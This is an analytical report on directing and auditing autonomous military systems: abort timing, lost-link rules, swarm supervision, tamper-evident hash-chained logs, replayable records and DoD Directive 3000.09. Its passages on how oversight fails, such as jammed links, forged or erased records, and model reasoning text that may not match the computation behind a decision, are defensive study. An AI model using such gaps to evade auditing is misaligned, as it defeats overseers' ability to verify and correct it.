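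*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) scores the colours from 3 for green to 0 for red and adds up the scores for each team member. These totals can mislead. In a task with four parts, a vehicle that does three well and cannot do the fourth scores 9. A vehicle that does one part well and the other three with occasional errors also scores 9, but only the second vehicle could finish the job alone.

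### Asking the people who do the work

Designers rarely know a military job well enough to fill in such a table themselves. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) describes how to get the information from those who do. The guide, from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, recommends 90-minute interviews with at least three to five people in each role. The first half-hour covers the person's duties and the automation they already use, and the remaining hour focuses on specific incidents. To learn about directability, for example, the interviewer asks about times when the person had to improvise a plan quickly, and what they would have needed to know to direct a machine's response.

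Analysts then sort the notes under ten themes, including directability, and write requirements. They can start with a general requirement, such as that the operator must be able to redirect the automation's tasks, and make it specific. For an automated telescope, McDermott and colleagues turn this requirement into one command to change the scan pattern and another to intervene if the system starts to close the dome. Analysts can also start with a quotation. One interviewee for an Army planning tool wanted to override the software's terrain analysis because a dry creek bed may be impassable after three days of rain. To know when to use the override, the planner must also be able to see that the route crosses the creek.

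McDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their general requirements may contradict each other, because no single system has to meet them all. Some are also too broad to check. One requires the system to behave as the operator expects in all circumstances, which no finite set of trials could establish. Under another, automation must not prevent an operator from exceeding normal operating limits when the operator thinks it necessary. On a weapon, this could let an operator override a limit the commander had set, so the designers would have to specify whose decision takes precedence.

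The MITRE group also tried out a matching evaluation in July 2017 on Advanced IMPACT, a prototype for commanding several unmanned vehicles through ready-made plans called plays. Operators could pause or cancel a play quickly, but the evaluation found that they needed faster ways to move vehicles from one play to another. A vehicle with a failed sensor carried on until the operator noticed. The group had first written the evaluation as a questionnaire, but interviews worked better because the written answers got shorter and less useful as people went through it.

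In *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, a study for the Office of Naval Research, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 experts on unmanned systems. Six helped list the tasks that operators perform during a mission. Thirteen, all from a commercial drone maker, then rated each task on a five-step scale from fully human to fully autonomous, first for how it was done at the time and then for how it should be done in about 20 years. The other eight, who trained Air Force drone crews, discussed what a supervisor would need to know about a problem that software had detected.

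The thirteen experts marked most existing tasks as fully human. For the future, they wanted software to do much more of the detecting and assessing of problems, but wanted people more involved in choosing what to do, especially at critical moments. That preference deserves some caution, because the interviewers had told them beforehand that a human supervisor would always be critical. Their reports about existing equipment are firmer evidence. Operators wrote on their screens with dry-erase markers to flag important readings and to record starting values for comparison. One expert said, "It feels like 90% of our training involves developing and teaching work-arounds". On future displays, the trainers wanted to see the type and severity of a problem at once, and were willing to look up details such as its exact duration.

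The Marine Corps has studied the same needs in UTACC, a programme that aims to put robots into fireteams, its smallest infantry units. Earlier UTACC research dealt with Marines working right beside a robot. *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication* (Fout and Ploski, 2018) looked at what has to pass between the fireteam and higher headquarters. A Marine next to the robot may need to know that it is about to turn, but a company commander probably only needs to know whether it will reach the crossroads in time. Fout and Ploski, both Marine majors, wanted the Corps to assess a machine against set standards for its tasks, as it already assesses Marines, and their thesis proposes measures for doing so.

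### From setting goals to aborting

*AI Enabling Technologies* describes directability as a range from infrequent, coarse control to continuous, fine control. Military operators need commands at several points on this range.

The coarsest way to direct an autonomous system is to set a goal. A commander might order a vehicle to search a channel by dawn and leave the route to the software. The commander can also set limits, but these depend on what the machine can measure. A time limit needs only a working clock. An area limit fails if spoofing has corrupted the vehicle's estimate of its position, and a limit on target types relies on the recognition software, which may itself fail.

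Redirecting a system means changing its task while it is working. McDermott and colleagues want operators to be able to do this when the situation changes or when they know something that the algorithms cannot take into account. Johnson and colleagues count suggestions and warnings as direction, as well as orders. An operator who reports a crewed boat 200 metres to the north is therefore directing the vehicle if it can use the report to replan.

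A veto blocks one proposed action and lets the mission continue. Cook and Smallman's scale distinguishes two forms. Under "management by consent" (human in the loop), the software acts only if a person approves. Under "management by exception" (human on the loop), it acts unless a person objects within a given time.

An abort ends the task, and designers have to decide what state it leaves the machine in. *A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* (2022) describes a walking robot whose software detects a fall, clears its internal state and waits for a new goal. Otherwise the robot might start walking again as soon as somebody set it upright. An undersea vehicle needs a similar rule, because "stop" could mean hovering, sinking to the seabed or surfacing, and these carry different risks in a minefield.

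The commander and designers also have to decide in advance what the system does if it loses its link, because nobody can instruct it after that. An aircraft may turn for home. An undersea vehicle may surface to regain a signal, at the risk of being seen or hitting a ship. Continuing the mission is usually harmless for a survey but may be very dangerous for a weapon. The designers must also choose how long the signal must be gone before the system treats the link as lost. If they choose a few seconds, brief interruptions will keep breaking off the mission, but if they choose ten minutes, the system will run for that long with nobody able to stop it.

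The original 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that a weapon with a degraded or lost link would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected (quoted in Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017, *Humans and Autonomy*). That clause does not cover a target that the operator did select but has since recognised as a mistake.

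### Taking over suddenly

The Board's warning about people who must suddenly take over from automation applies to several of these commands. An operator who has been steering a vehicle by hand knows where it is, what it was meant to be doing and how it has been responding, but one who has only been supervising may have to find this out after something has gone wrong, while the situation is still changing. Automation also tends to fail in conditions its designers did not foresee, so the operator takes over when the task is hardest and with the least preparation. Any Patriot crew member who doubted the software's label would have faced this problem.

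Displays can make this worse. Cook and Smallman describe an alert that told pilots of the MQ-9 Reaper drone that the aircraft was not close to its assigned altitude. Sometimes the aircraft was temporarily prioritizing speed and would correct its altitude by itself. At other times a lever in the control station was not fully forward, and the aircraft would not recover unless the pilot acted. The alert was the same in both cases, so pilots had to search several other displays to find out whether they needed to act, even though the system already had the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

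The Reaper pilots were reacting to a deviation that had already occurred. Cook and Smallman wanted displays that show trends, so that an operator could notice a reading drifting away from normal and investigate before it set off an alarm. McDermott and colleagues require automation to alert operators early enough for them to intervene effectively, and to degrade gradually so that operators have time to recover. They also want it to interrupt people only when appropriate, which can conflict with the need for timely alerts, for example when an operator on a radio call needs a warning immediately.

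Too much explanation can hinder an operator judging a machine's proposals. The Army Research Laboratory studied this in simulations with RoboLeader, a software agent that supervises several vehicles and reports to a person. In the convoy studies that Barnes and colleagues summarise, participants supervised an unmanned ground vehicle, an unmanned aircraft and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats all around their own vehicle. The agent suggested route changes when something unexpected happened, and the researchers varied how much of its reasoning participants saw. Short text explanations reduced misuse of the automation, but superfluous information worsened performance.

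The same research programme found that results also depended on participants' gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in controlling their own attention. An explanation that suits one operator may therefore overload another. The experiments are useful evidence for designers of planning aids but less informative about weapons, because someone weighing a new convoy route generally has longer to read than someone deciding whether to stop an attack.

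### When the abort button comes too late

Designers can check whether an operator has time to intervene by adding up how long each step takes. Suppose a drone begins its final dive eight seconds before impact, and the dive is the operator's first sign that the drone has chosen the wrong vehicle. The operator takes three seconds to notice the mistake and four to decide to abort. The command takes one second to reach the drone, which needs two more to pull out. These steps take ten seconds in total, so the drone hits the vehicle even though the abort button works.

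In this example, transmission and pulling out together take three seconds, so the operator has to press the button within five seconds of the start of the dive. A faster link could save at most one second, which would not be enough. If the display showed the drone's choice of target five seconds before the dive, the operator would have thirteen seconds for a ten-second job. It is therefore better to invest in predictability, even though the failure looks like a control problem.

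An average can hide cases where operators run out of time. If operators have eight seconds and need seven on average, a tired or busy operator may well take nine. The time budget should be based on the slow cases and include the time an operator needs to finish dealing with something else.

### How many vehicles can one person direct?

Researchers estimate how many vehicles one operator can handle, known as the fan-out, by dividing neglect time by interaction time and adding one. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can operate acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to spend with it each time. If a vehicle can operate alone for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to six others before returning to it, for a total of seven.

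The estimate is an upper limit. Seven vehicles at 15 seconds each take up 105 seconds, the whole of one vehicle's cycle, which leaves the operator no time to talk to the commander or think. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to switch between vehicles. If the operator needs five seconds to recall what each vehicle was doing, interaction time rises to 20 seconds and the fan-out falls to 5.5, or five whole vehicles.

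It also assumes that the vehicles will need attention one at a time. Barnes and colleagues point out that neglect and interaction times are useful only if operators can schedule their attention predictably, which combat often makes impractical. If jamming affected all seven vehicles at once, the operator would reach the last one after 90 seconds, too late for an eight-second window. Cook and Smallman also noted that an earlier attempt to have one person control several Predator drones had limited success.

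The best-known evidence for much larger numbers comes from DARPA's OFFSET programme, which tested swarms of small ground and air robots at Army urban training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. They measured the workload of their team's two swarm commanders during the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Each commander worked alone in a virtual-reality headset, with a three-dimensional model of the site and no direct view of the robots. An algorithm estimated each commander's overall workload from measurements of mental effort, speech, hearing and physical activity, and from modelled values for vision.

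The algorithm classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 usable estimates. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that earlier theories and experiments, mostly with ground robots, had shown workload rising with the number of robots, often reducing performance. She explained in Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that the OFFSET commanders frequently crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time. They still completed their missions.

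This result is consistent with a fan-out of seven, because the commanders mostly did not direct individual robots. They chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and software picked suitable robots nearby. The team had also prepared mission plans and refined them in simulation beforehand. One picture of the interface shows six sub-swarms starting a mission, which the formula would allow. Commanders could direct a group quickly, but they could not have followed what each robot was about to do.

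The exercise was easier than war in ways that affect direction. Machine-readable tags stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives, so the robots had only to read a code and look it up. Adams and colleagues assumed that the commander would have reliable, fast data links near the battle, although individual robots regularly dropped out of contact when they lost line of sight to the base station. The only two commanders belonged to the team that built the system and needed training to use it, so it is hard to tell how soldiers from an ordinary unit would have done. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends that evaluations report how much a person and robot have trained together and separate their competence as a team from the robot's own.

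The low share of overloaded readings may also understate how often overload would interfere with an abort, because workload is likely to rise when something goes wrong. A commander who is overloaded 3 per cent of the time could still be overloaded on most of the occasions when a robot needs stopping.

### Jamming and speed

A sceptic may object that all of this assumes a working link and a fairly slow fight. A capable opponent will jam the link, and some engagements end before an operator can intervene. If so, operators will be unable to direct their systems in the wars those systems were bought for, even though they can do so in exercises.

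Barnes and colleagues accept that people cannot approve every decision when conditions change quickly, and that software should handle some urgent tasks, such as avoiding collisions. They also describe a compromise for missile defence in which an operator can override the automation until a critical time limit, after which the system responds by itself.

Defenders of directability reply that setting limits before launch is also a form of direction, because those limits still apply when jamming cuts the link. A commander can decide beforehand how long a drone may continue without contact. At 120 kilometres an hour, a drone allowed ten minutes can travel 20 kilometres unsupervised, whereas one allowed two minutes can travel four. The commander can also confine the drone to an area without civilians or forbid it to attack while out of contact.

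The reply works, but it means nobody can use information that arrives after launch. If an ambulance drives into the permitted area, or the two sides agree a ceasefire, the drone will continue under its old orders. By the Defense Science Board's definition, such a drone is not directable, however carefully the commander has limited it. Its safety then depends on its predictability, and therefore on whether conditions stay within its envelope of competence. The commander also has to make the decision in advance and anticipate the ambulance, which an operator might have seen.

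An operator's inability to reach a system matters more the longer it lasts and the more the system can do in that time. The situation has little time to change during the seconds a missile interceptor flies towards an incoming warhead, but it can change a great deal while an armed drone circles a town for three hours. Between these extremes, designers can arrange regular opportunities to intervene. An undersea vehicle that surfaces every hour can receive new orders each time, but the commander who launches it has to be willing to accept whatever it might do in between.

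## What record does an auditor need of what the system did and why?

An undersea vehicle that surfaces once an hour is out of contact between surfacings, so its own record may be the only evidence of what it did and why. Under the Defense Science Board's definition, that record must survive, resist alteration, be understandable to people and cover the system's reasoning.

### What the four conditions demand

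Designers have to protect the record from whatever ended the mission, such as a flooded hull or a dead battery. They also have to decide whether the software acts before or after it records its reasons. If the mine-hunting vehicle marks a lane as clear and then stores its reasons, a power failure between the two steps will leave a result with no explanation. Storing the reasons first avoids this, but the software then has to wait for confirmation that the entry has been saved. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) examines the overhead of such guarantees when software records its policy decisions. A short wait is harmless when a vehicle is classifying a mine, but the designers of a missile interceptor would have to account for it in the system's response time.

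The record must also last until somebody asks for it. A ship may strike a mine weeks after the lane was declared clear, and by then the crew may have wiped the underwater vehicle's memory to make room for later missions.

Anyone who can write to ordinary computer memory can usually overwrite it, so engineers aim for tamper evidence, which means a later check will reveal any change.

An understandable record differs from the logs that most software keeps. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that ordinary log entries are meant to help developers during an incident. Their format is loose, and nothing guarantees that every decision is logged. In the audit record the paper proposes, every decision gets one entry in a fixed format, and the components that carry it out add what they did. If the vehicle's planner commands a second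 look at a contact and the motor controller rejects the command because the battery is low, an investigator will find both the command and the rejection in the same entry.

The reasoning of some kinds of software is easier to record than that of others. A route planner compares options using rules that people wrote, so it can store each option, its estimated cost and the rule that decided between them. An investigator might read that the vehicle did not make a second pass because doing so would have left two lanes unsearched, and might judge that a bad reason. Software that labels sonar images often cannot provide a comparable record.

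### What the record should contain

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers of AI agents to log inputs, parameters, outputs and outcomes, and traces of reasoning such as how the agent divided up its goal and which plans it rejected. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, adds the sources of the training data and any changes to the model's parameters. Neither list is specific to military systems. The table below adapts them to the case where a ship strikes a mine that the vehicle had labelled a rock.

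| Contents | In the mine-strike case | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor inputs | The original sonar image, with depth and speed | Whether the mine was visible in the data |
| The vehicle's own condition | Estimated position and its margin of error, battery, faults | Whether the vehicle was where it reported being |
| Software and model version | Version numbers and a copy of the recognition model | Whether testers had examined this version |
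| Settings and limits | Search area, permitted actions, the score at which the software accepts a label | Whether the vehicle stayed within its orders |
| Options considered | Look again, ask the operator, or move on, with the planner's reasons | Whether a safer choice was available |
| Confidence | A score of 0.62 for "rock" and 0.35 for "mine" | Whether the software passed on its doubt |
| Human commands and displays | Who confirmed "rock", and the picture on their screen | Whether the operator had enough to go on |
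| Times | When the vehicle sensed, decided, sent, received and acted | Whether anyone could have intervened |

An auditor can read a score of 0.62 as a 62 per cent chance that the object was a rock only if testers have checked that the software is right about 62 per cent of the time when it gives that score.

A version number at the start of a log file may not identify the software that made a particular decision. The Board expected autonomous systems to receive updates over the air, possibly between contacts. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) therefore calls for every log entry to include the model version and its configuration. If the software learns during the mission, its behaviour changes without anyone issuing a new version, so the vehicle would also have to save copies of the model as it changes.

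The record can easily omit what the operator's display showed, since the display may be on a ship many miles from the vehicle. Suppose the link was slow and the operator confirmed "rock" from a small, compressed picture. An investigator who sees only the vehicle's sharp original image will think the operator was careless. The Vincennes inquiry could avoid this kind of mistake because the ship's tapes recorded what the consoles had displayed.

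Timestamps from different clocks can also put events in the wrong order. An operator may press abort at 14:03:20 by the control station's clock, while the drone's log gives 14:03:22 as the last moment it could have aborted. If the two clocks could differ by three seconds, an auditor can't tell from the timestamps whether the command was in time. If the drone logs each command as it arrives, in sequence with its own decisions, the auditor can see the order of events. Measuring how long the command took to arrive still requires clocks that agree.

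The *HALO Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June 2026, would require records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions", including the name of the accountable commander. The records would have to be detailed enough for a later review of whether an engagement complied with the rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would also require records of target selection data and logic.

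These phrases are vague. "Decision logic" might mean the reasons for one choice or the program that makes every choice, so a manufacturer could claim to have supplied it by handing over the source code. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the Senate bills and finds that they give relatively little guidance on what the military must keep to reconstruct a decision. Listing every sensor in a law would be impractical, but the law could require that an independent team be able to reproduce a decision from the record, which would be easier to check.

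### A separate recorder

The Board cited the Navy's Aegis combat system as an example of how to build a recorder. In a conventional system, one "in-line" processor drives both the displays and the system's actions. Aegis has an additional "on-line processor or recorder", which runs new functions alongside the old ones. The operator can see what a new function would do before anyone installs it in the processor that controls the ship's weapons.

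According to the Board, the second processor can also serve as a black box by capturing the inputs and the sequence of decisions for later analysis. The Board did not report how much the Aegis processor stores. It listed other potential uses, such as checking that commands are valid, rehearsing missions and explaining a robot's actions to its operator.

A separate recorder can keep running when the main software fails, and it does not take computing time from control. If the main processor has no means of changing stored entries, an error or intruder there cannot alter them. Designers need to connect the recorder directly to the sensors, because if it receives only the main processor's interpretations, it will save the label "rock" but lose the sonar image.

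Trial functions can also cause confusion. While testing new recognition software, the second processor may label a contact "mine" while the main processor labels it "rock". The record must show which processor was in control, or an investigator may believe that the vehicle recognised the mine and ignored it.

Aircraft flight recorders are the usual model for devices that record what a system did. One recorder stores instrument and control readings, another stores cockpit sound, and both have casings that can survive a crash. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* proposes a similar recorder for automated systems. It would store detailed data on the system's behaviour and surroundings so that independent analysts can reconstruct events, find causes and assign responsibility.

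Flight recorders are a good model for the hardware but a weaker one for recording the system's reasoning. Accident investigators learn what pilots were thinking partly by listening to recordings of their conversations. An unmanned vehicle has no conversations, so its designers must choose in advance which internal values to save, and they may leave out one that an investigator needs. Airlines also want search teams to recover their recorders, whereas a navy may prefer that nobody recovers a vehicle it has lost in enemy waters.

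### How a hash chain exposes tampering

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always produce the same hash, and even a tiny change to the data produces a very different one. With a good function, nobody knows a practical way to construct other data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the recorder computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. For entries *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on and a hash function *H*, the first hash is *h*₁ = *H*(*e*₁), and every later one is *h*ₙ = *H*(*e*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁). Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

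Suppose entry 41 contains the label "mine", and after the accident somebody changes it to "rock". An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 41 will find that it no longer matches the stored one. The forger can replace the stored hash, but the hash of entry 42 was computed from the old one, so entry 42 will then fail the check. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every hash from there to the end of the file.

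A hash chain by itself catches only a careless forger, because someone who controls the whole file can rewrite the entries and quickly recompute every hash on an ordinary computer, so that the new record passes every check. To make such changes detectable, the recorder has to store a hash somewhere the forger cannot reach. A vehicle that surfaces every hour could send its latest hash, typically 32 bytes, to a command outside the unit that operates it. If anyone later changes an earlier entry, the recomputed hash will not match the stored one. Entries made since the last surfacing stay unprotected until the next, so a forger could still rewrite or delete up to an hour of the record.

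*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) proposes that an AI agent also sign each action with a private cryptographic key tied to its identity. The signature lets an auditor establish which device produced an entry, but an enemy who captures the device may obtain the key and sign false entries. Forward-secure logs, which predate current AI systems, limit this damage by periodically replacing the key and destroying the old one, so that the enemy cannot forge entries from earlier periods.

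Signatures are especially useful when machines act on each other's messages. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may work alongside those of allied forces. If an American drone attacked a vehicle that an allied drone had reported as hostile, and only the American drone kept a record, the ally could deny having sent the report. *AUDITA* (2026) describes an earlier system, PeerReview, in which every machine signs its messages and records them in a tamper-evident log, which witnesses then audit. Auditors can link a fault they detect to the machine responsible, and a false accusation against a machine that behaved correctly can always be refuted.

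None of these techniques ensures that an entry is true. If an enemy has spoofed the vehicle's satellite navigation, an intact chain will preserve a false position. A chain also cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. Designers can reduce that problem by making the recorder write at fixed intervals, so that gaps are easy to notice, but an object that the sonar missed will still have no entry.

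### How much storage it takes

If a vehicle writes ten 2 kB entries a second for eight hours, it produces 288,000 entries, or 576 MB. A 32-byte hash for each entry adds about 9 MB. This fits easily on a cheap memory card, so a manufacturer has little reason to leave out settings, options and commands to save space.

Video at 10 Mbit/s takes 36 GB over the same eight hours, more than 60 times as much as the written entries. One vehicle can still store that, but a fleet of 100, each working one such shift a day, would add 3.6 TB daily, which somebody would have to copy, index and guard.

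Transmitting the data during the mission is harder than storing it. The written entries alone would need a steady 160 kbit/s. Eight hours of entries would take more than five days to send over a 10 kbit/s link, so most of the record has to stay on board until the vehicle returns.

Recording continuously and deleting surplus video once the period in which an inquiry might need it has passed is better than saving images only when the software makes a decision. Saving one minute of video for each of 30 contacts would reduce the total to 2.25 GB, and would preserve the relevant images if the vehicle detected a mine but classified it as a rock. But if the vehicle failed to detect the mine, no decision would trigger the recording, and the image that would have explained the accident would be lost.

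### Why a neural network leaves no readable reasoning

A neural network that classifies sonar images starts with the brightness of each point in the image. Its first layer multiplies these numbers by stored weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the new numbers to the next layer, which does the same. The last layer produces a score for each label. Developers set the weights with a program that adjusts them over many examples, so generally no person chose any single weight for a reason.

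Designers could save every number in this calculation. For a network with 20 million weights, the record of one decision would include at least 20 million multiplications. The record would be complete and accurate, but an investigator could check all of it without finding a step stating that the object was too irregular to be a mine, because the software contains no such statement to save.

The Board thought that software that learns might record its reasoning and report how it reached intermediate decisions. This is realistic for a planner but much less so for a deep neural network, which makes the Board's definition hard to apply to such networks. In a note on the clause that added the word "auditable" to Directive 3000.09, Scharre (2023) explains in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that deep neural networks often have problems with transparency and explainability. The HALO Act requires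 only that a weapon's technology be explainable "to the greatest extent possible".

Replaying the decision is the best substitute. If the record holds the original image, the exact model and all the settings, investigators can rerun the software and confirm that it produces the same label. Some programs make random choices, so the recorder must save either those choices or the seed, the starting number that generates them. *AUDITA* includes fields for the seed and for a hash of the model, and traces the idea to an earlier system that logged inputs and random choices.

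Investigators can then change one thing in the image at a time, such as removing the haze caused by silt or brightening the object's shadow. If the label changes from "rock" to "mine" when the haze is removed, silt probably contributed to the mistake. If the label stays "rock" in every version, the investigators have reason to look at the training examples instead. These experiments show what the software responds to, which engineers often need to know to prevent the same mistake.

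Replay has limits even with a perfect record. Some processors add numbers in a varying order, and the tiny rounding differences can change the result in a borderline case, so the record should keep the original result as well as the means to reproduce it. If investigators change a decision during a longer replay, such as by making the vehicle turn back for a second look, the recorded sonar data no longer fit because the real vehicle never took that route. They have to use a simulator from that point on, and their findings depend on how well it represents the seabed.

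Other tools try to explain a decision after the fact. One kind produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the label. A map centred on the edge of the sonar frame would be a useful sign that the software was relying on something irrelevant. But a map centred on the object will look much the same whether the software was responding to the object's outline, its shadow or the disturbed sand around it. Another kind fits a simple set of rules to the network's answers for similar images. People can read these rules, but the rules describe a second program that agrees with the network only some of the time.

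A language model can write out its reasoning in plain English, but that text is not a dependable record of why it made a decision. The text is also model output, and it may not match the computation behind the decision.

An auditor should therefore distinguish what the system recorded at the time (the image, score and version) from what somebody worked out afterwards (the heat map). The heat map deserves the same scrutiny as an expert witness's opinion. For the neural part of a system, designers would do better to promise that others can reproduce a decision than to promise a readable account of the reasoning behind it.

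### Records that auditors never get

An attack drone that hits its target usually destroys its own recorder. The launching unit can keep a copy of everything it loaded before launch, including the software version, the orders and the limits. The drone's sensor data and decisions after launch are lost unless it transmits them before impact. A 2 kB log entry with a 100 kB picture of the target takes about five seconds to send at 160 kbit/s. This is possible if the link works, but jamming may block the transmission, and transmitting may help the enemy locate the drone.

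An enemy that captures the system may also get its record. The Board warned that autonomous systems will carry information of intelligence value, such as the commander's intent, mission orders, target parameters and rules of engagement. It suggested that a simulator on board a robot could predict when the robot was about to be compromised and force it to erase key data and programs. Such an erasure would conflict with the Board's demand for a preserved record. An enemy might also provoke an erasure deliberately, and a unit with something to hide could erase the record itself and blame the enemy.

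Encryption can ease the conflict between keeping a record for auditors and denying it to a captor. The recorder encrypts each entry with a public key, and only a headquarters holds the private key that decrypts it, so neither the vehicle nor a captor can read the entries. The vehicle still needs its current orders in usable form and may have to erase those if it is captured.

Classification keeps records from outsiders even when the records survive intact. The HALO Act would give relevant Department personnel with the necessary clearance access to a weapon's technology and data sources. This excludes most of the public and the families of people killed by mistake. Just Security observes that decisions are even harder to reconstruct because many operations are classified. For example, the full report on the Patriot shootdowns remains secret.

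A Merkle tree would let the military release one entry and prove that it belongs to the original record without releasing the rest. The tree combines the hashes of entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash remains. The military would need to lodge that final hash with an outside body before releasing any entries. For a record of 288,000 entries, the proof for one entry needs 19 further hashes, or 608 bytes. An inquiry could then verify the ten seconds before a strike while the rest of the mission stays secret. The military would still choose which entries to release, so the method cannot show that the withheld ones are harmless.

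An outside reader also needs to know which procedures a unit was supposed to follow. NDTV, citing a Bloomberg review, reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without releasing it publicly, although the document is unclassified. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If practice moves in the direction the doctrine describes, fewer people will have made decisions they can later explain, and investigators will depend more on the machine's record.

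### Who reads the records?

A record prevents nothing unless someone reviews it. The Singapore Consensus refers to "authorised parties" who must be able to verify what an agent did, and someone has to decide who those parties are. The unit will usually review the record first, because it has the vehicle and needs to know whether to send it out again. But after a death or the loss of a ship, the reviewers should come from outside both the unit and the manufacturer.

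Naming one responsible person helps only if that person has real authority. *Who Governs the Machine?* calls for each AI system to have a designated human owner who is accountable in substance as well as in form. An officer who must sign off on hundreds of records a day and has no power to ground the system would be accountable in little more than form.

There may be more decisions than people can review. Just Security cites reports that American forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran. If each target took two hours to review, reviewing that day's targets would take 50 people a 40-hour week. The same article reports that the Trump administration has significantly cut resources for civilian-harm assessments and after-action reviews. Liang adds that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds.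 Under the Senate committee's draft, that office would check that autonomous weapons work as expected.

Reviewers could examine a random sample instead, but small samples miss rare faults. Suppose 10 of 1,000 decisions contain a serious error. A random sample of 50 has only about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one, and reviewers would need to examine about 260 for a 95 per cent chance. At two hours each, that would take 520 hours. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise an error when they see it. They can do better by adding suspicious-looking cases, such as those with low confidence scores or those in which an operator approved a label within a second or two.

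Near misses deserve the same attention because they reveal a fault before it kills anyone, but they leave no wreck or victim to prompt an inquiry. According to Liang, the Senate committee's draft would set up a repository for near misses, system failures and unintended behaviour. Its contents will depend on what units recognise as an incident. Just Security found that most of the Senate bills concentrate on technical failures and few specifically require reports of civilian harm or of operators relying too much on a system. If an operator accepts a wrong label from software that is otherwise working normally, the unit might report nothing, and nobody would have a reason to open the record.

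## Which rules now require direction and audit, and how binding are they?

In the United States, the main rule on direction and audit is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It excludes unarmed platforms, even autonomous ones, so it does not apply to the mine-hunting vehicle in the earlier examples. If the Navy armed that vehicle with an explosive charge and let it choose which contacts to destroy, the designers would have to provide controls, status feedback and some means of audit, and senior officials would have to approve the vehicle.

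The directive binds the services, commands and defence agencies, but it is an internal order, not a law. The Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and in June 2026 the President told them to update it.

### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter signed the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which kept most of the clauses on direction with small changes.

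| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Trained operators must readily understand it | The same, for instance by showing which actions fall to the operator and which to the system |
| Feedback on system status | "Traceable" | "Transparent" |
| Switching functions on and off | Clear procedures for trained operators | The same |
| Limits on an engagement | The time that commander and operator intend | Adds the intended area and other relevant constraints |
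| If the weapon cannot keep to them | Stop, or "seek" more human input before continuing | Stop, or "obtain" more operator input before continuing |
| Lost or degraded link | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select new targets | No separate clause |
| Audit | No clause | Relevant personnel can audit and explain the technologies and data sources |

The new limit on area rules out attacks that a time limit alone would allow, since a fast drone can keep to its time limit and still attack something many kilometres from where the commander expected.

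The change from "seek" to "obtain" may matter more. Read literally, the 2012 text allowed a weapon to request input, receive no reply and continue. The 2023 text requires the weapon to receive the input, so it must stop if jamming blocks the reply.

Other wording became weaker. The 2012 version of the directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons behaved in these ways, but the 2023 version requires them only to provide "sufficient confidence". The newer wording better reflects what tests can establish, but the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient.

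Neither version sets a time within which a weapon must respond to a command to stop, so a weapon can satisfy the clause on deactivation even if its abort command takes effect too late. The 2023 definition of an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon comes closer to the Defense Science Board's idea of timely intervention, because operators must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". But this applies only to weapons in that category, and senior officials can still approve an autonomous weapon that nobody can recall.

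Removing the lost-link clause changed little about which weapons need senior approval. Under the 2012 text, a weapon that picked new targets after losing contact did not qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption and needed that approval. The 2023 text leads to much the same result, because a semi-autonomous weapon is by definition intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. However, the old clause explicitly required designers to deal with lost links. Lost links now fall under the general duty to minimise failures, which the Department of Defense defines to include jamming and degraded communications.

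### Does the directive require a human in the loop?

Neither version of the directive requires a person to authorise each attack, although many people believe otherwise. The directive explains how officials may approve autonomous weapons. That process would have no purpose if a person had to authorise each attack, because no weapon would then meet the directive's definition of autonomous.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require people to exercise that judgment at the moment of attack. Before development begins, reviewers check whether the weapon's design allows for such judgment in its planned use. A commander who chooses the area, duration and type of target before launch might therefore satisfy the rule.

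The directive does not forbid autonomous weapons that select people as targets, but these need senior approval because its exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on materiel (equipment).

### What the audit clause covers

The clause added in 2023 requires technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". It is the directive's closest equivalent to the Board's auditability, but it covers the technologies and data used to build the system, whereas the Board wanted a record of each decision.

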